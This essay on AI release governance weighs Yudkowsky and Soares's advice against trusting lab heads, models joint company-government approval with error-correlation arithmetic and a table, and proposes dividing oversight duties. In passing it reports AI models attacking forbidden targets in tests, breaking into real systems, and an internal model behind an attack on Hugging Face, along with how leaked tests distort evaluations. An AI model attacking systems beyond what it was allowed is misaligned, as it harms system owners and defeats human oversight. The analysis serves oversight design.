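Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, on the book's website, they advise politicians to give the heads of AI labs no influence. Based on public reports and private dealings, they say the executives do not seem honest or rule-abiding enough to make deals with.

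They also think a lab head has little power to help. They expect that if Altman tried to close OpenAI, the company and Microsoft would resist and might replace him, and another lab would carry on anyway. They want a globally coordinated halt, planned with experts on chips, data centres and monitoring. If a government needs a lab leader's advice, they suggest Hassabis, with low confidence, because he is the only one they have seen consistently keep his word.

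They are right that a rule which needs Altman's consent is no check on Altman. Their advice is less convincing if it means ignoring what the labs know, since a regulator needs some source of information about how a model behaves. The public can safely let a lab refuse to release its own model, because a refusal endangers hardly anyone, but it is dangerous to treat the lab's approval as sufficient for release.

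Yudkowsky and Soares's plan also depends almost entirely on governments, and the American government did badly on openness in the Astra comparison. They could answer that enforcing a halt takes less judgement than deciding which models are safe. That is probably true, but the government would still need far-reaching powers to inspect and punish.

### What joint approval can and cannot do

One compromise is to require both the company and the government to approve a release. Suppose, using invented figures, that the company approves 10 percent of unsafe models and the government approves 20 percent. If their errors are independent, both approve 2 percent of unsafe models (0.1 × 0.2). If the government approves every unsafe model that the company approves, both approve 10 percent, which is no better than the company deciding alone.

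Between those extremes, the result depends on how closely the errors go together. Let a and b be the two error rates and r the correlation between the errors, which is 0 when they are independent:

chance that both are wrong = a × b + r × √[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]

With error rates of 10 and 20 percent, the probability that both are wrong is 0.02 + 0.12 × r, where r is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0.3 gives 5.6 percent, almost three times the 2 percent for independent errors. The highest correlation these two rates allow is two-thirds, which gives 10 percent.

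Joint approval also blocks more good models. If the company wrongly refuses 10 percent of safe releases and the government 20 percent, independently, both approve only 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent, and the joint rule refuses the other 28 percent. For 100 models, of which 10 are unsafe, and with the same correlation for both kinds of error, the results would be:

| Who must approve | Unsafe models approved (of 10) | Safe models refused (of 90) |
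|---|---|---|
| Company alone | 1 | 9 |
| Government alone | 2 | 18 |
| Both, with independent errors | 0.2 | 25.2 |
| Both, with a correlation of 0.3 | 0.56 | 22 |
| Both, with complete overlap | 1 | 18 |

Two independent approvers let through 0.8 fewer unsafe models than the company alone, but refuse 16.2 more safe ones. The joint rule is worthwhile if approving an unsafe model does more than about 20 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. At a correlation of 0.3, the ratio has to exceed 29. With complete overlap, the government's vote prevents no harm and holds back nine safe models.

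A ratio of 20 is plausible for a model rated Critical, because a refused lab can usually fix the problem and apply again, while a successful attack on a power grid can't be undone. The same ratio is hard to justify for an ordinary chatbot, which is a good argument for requiring joint approval of a few models rather than a general licence. But refusals also harm people, because defenders could use Astra to find flaws before attackers do, and each week of delay leaves those flaws open.

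### Why two approvers make the same mistake

Shared tests are the most likely cause. If officials had relied on the first hacking test that OpenAI gave Astra, any distortion from leaked test material would have affected their judgment too. A leak makes a model look more dangerous than it is if the test measures dangerous abilities, and safer if it measures good behaviour. OpenAI also built tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack to see whether models would go for forbidden targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56 percent of them, and Astra never did. An official who only reads that result has not checked it independently. The body Hassabis proposes would have a similar weakness at first, because it would develop its tests in consultation with the labs. He wants it to write its own tests later and keep them secret.

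Shared contractors can have the same effect, as when Google's and Meta's models both broke into real systems during tests run by Irregular.

Fear of a rival can push both approvers toward approval at the same time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and Treasury Secretary Bessent thinks much the same. Suppose half of all releases come just after a Chinese lab has launched a strong model, and both approvers make mistakes only then. In those periods the company approves 20 percent of unsafe models and the government 40 percent, so their average error rates are still 10 and 20 percent. But even if they never speak to each other, 8 percent of unsafe models get past both of them in those periods and 4 percent overall, twice the 2 percent expected if their errors were independent.

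People who move between government and AI companies take their assumptions with them. Dean Ball worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025 before he joined OpenAI. Such moves also give the government people who understand the labs, so a ban would deprive it of expertise. Anthropic suggests cooling-off periods after employment as one possible safeguard for evaluators. The same rule could apply to the officials who vote on a release.

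Outsiders could detect some of this overlap from how often the two approvers disagree, without knowing which models were really unsafe. With the invented error rates, two independent approvers would disagree on 26 percent of models, and two whose errors overlapped completely would disagree on 10 percent. A low disagreement rate could also mean that both are very accurate, and there are too few Critical models each year for a quick answer. Even so, each side should record its vote before seeing the other's, and both sides should publish their votes.

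### Dividing the work

The decision about a model like Astra could be split into parts. Congress would set by law how much risk the public should accept and which models need joint approval. The lab would measure what its model can do, and separately funded evaluators would test it again with tests the lab had never seen. The lab and an agency would then both have to approve the model. If officials discovered an imminent danger after release, they could order it shut down at once, but the order would lapse after a fixed number of days unless a judge upheld it.

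This arrangement would still fail if Congress set the limit carelessly, or if the agency's staff had only the lab's data. It would also not cover a dangerous model that a lab never releases, like the internal one behind the attack on Hugging Face. To cover such models, the vote would have to happen before a lab first uses a model internally, when the agency knows least about it.
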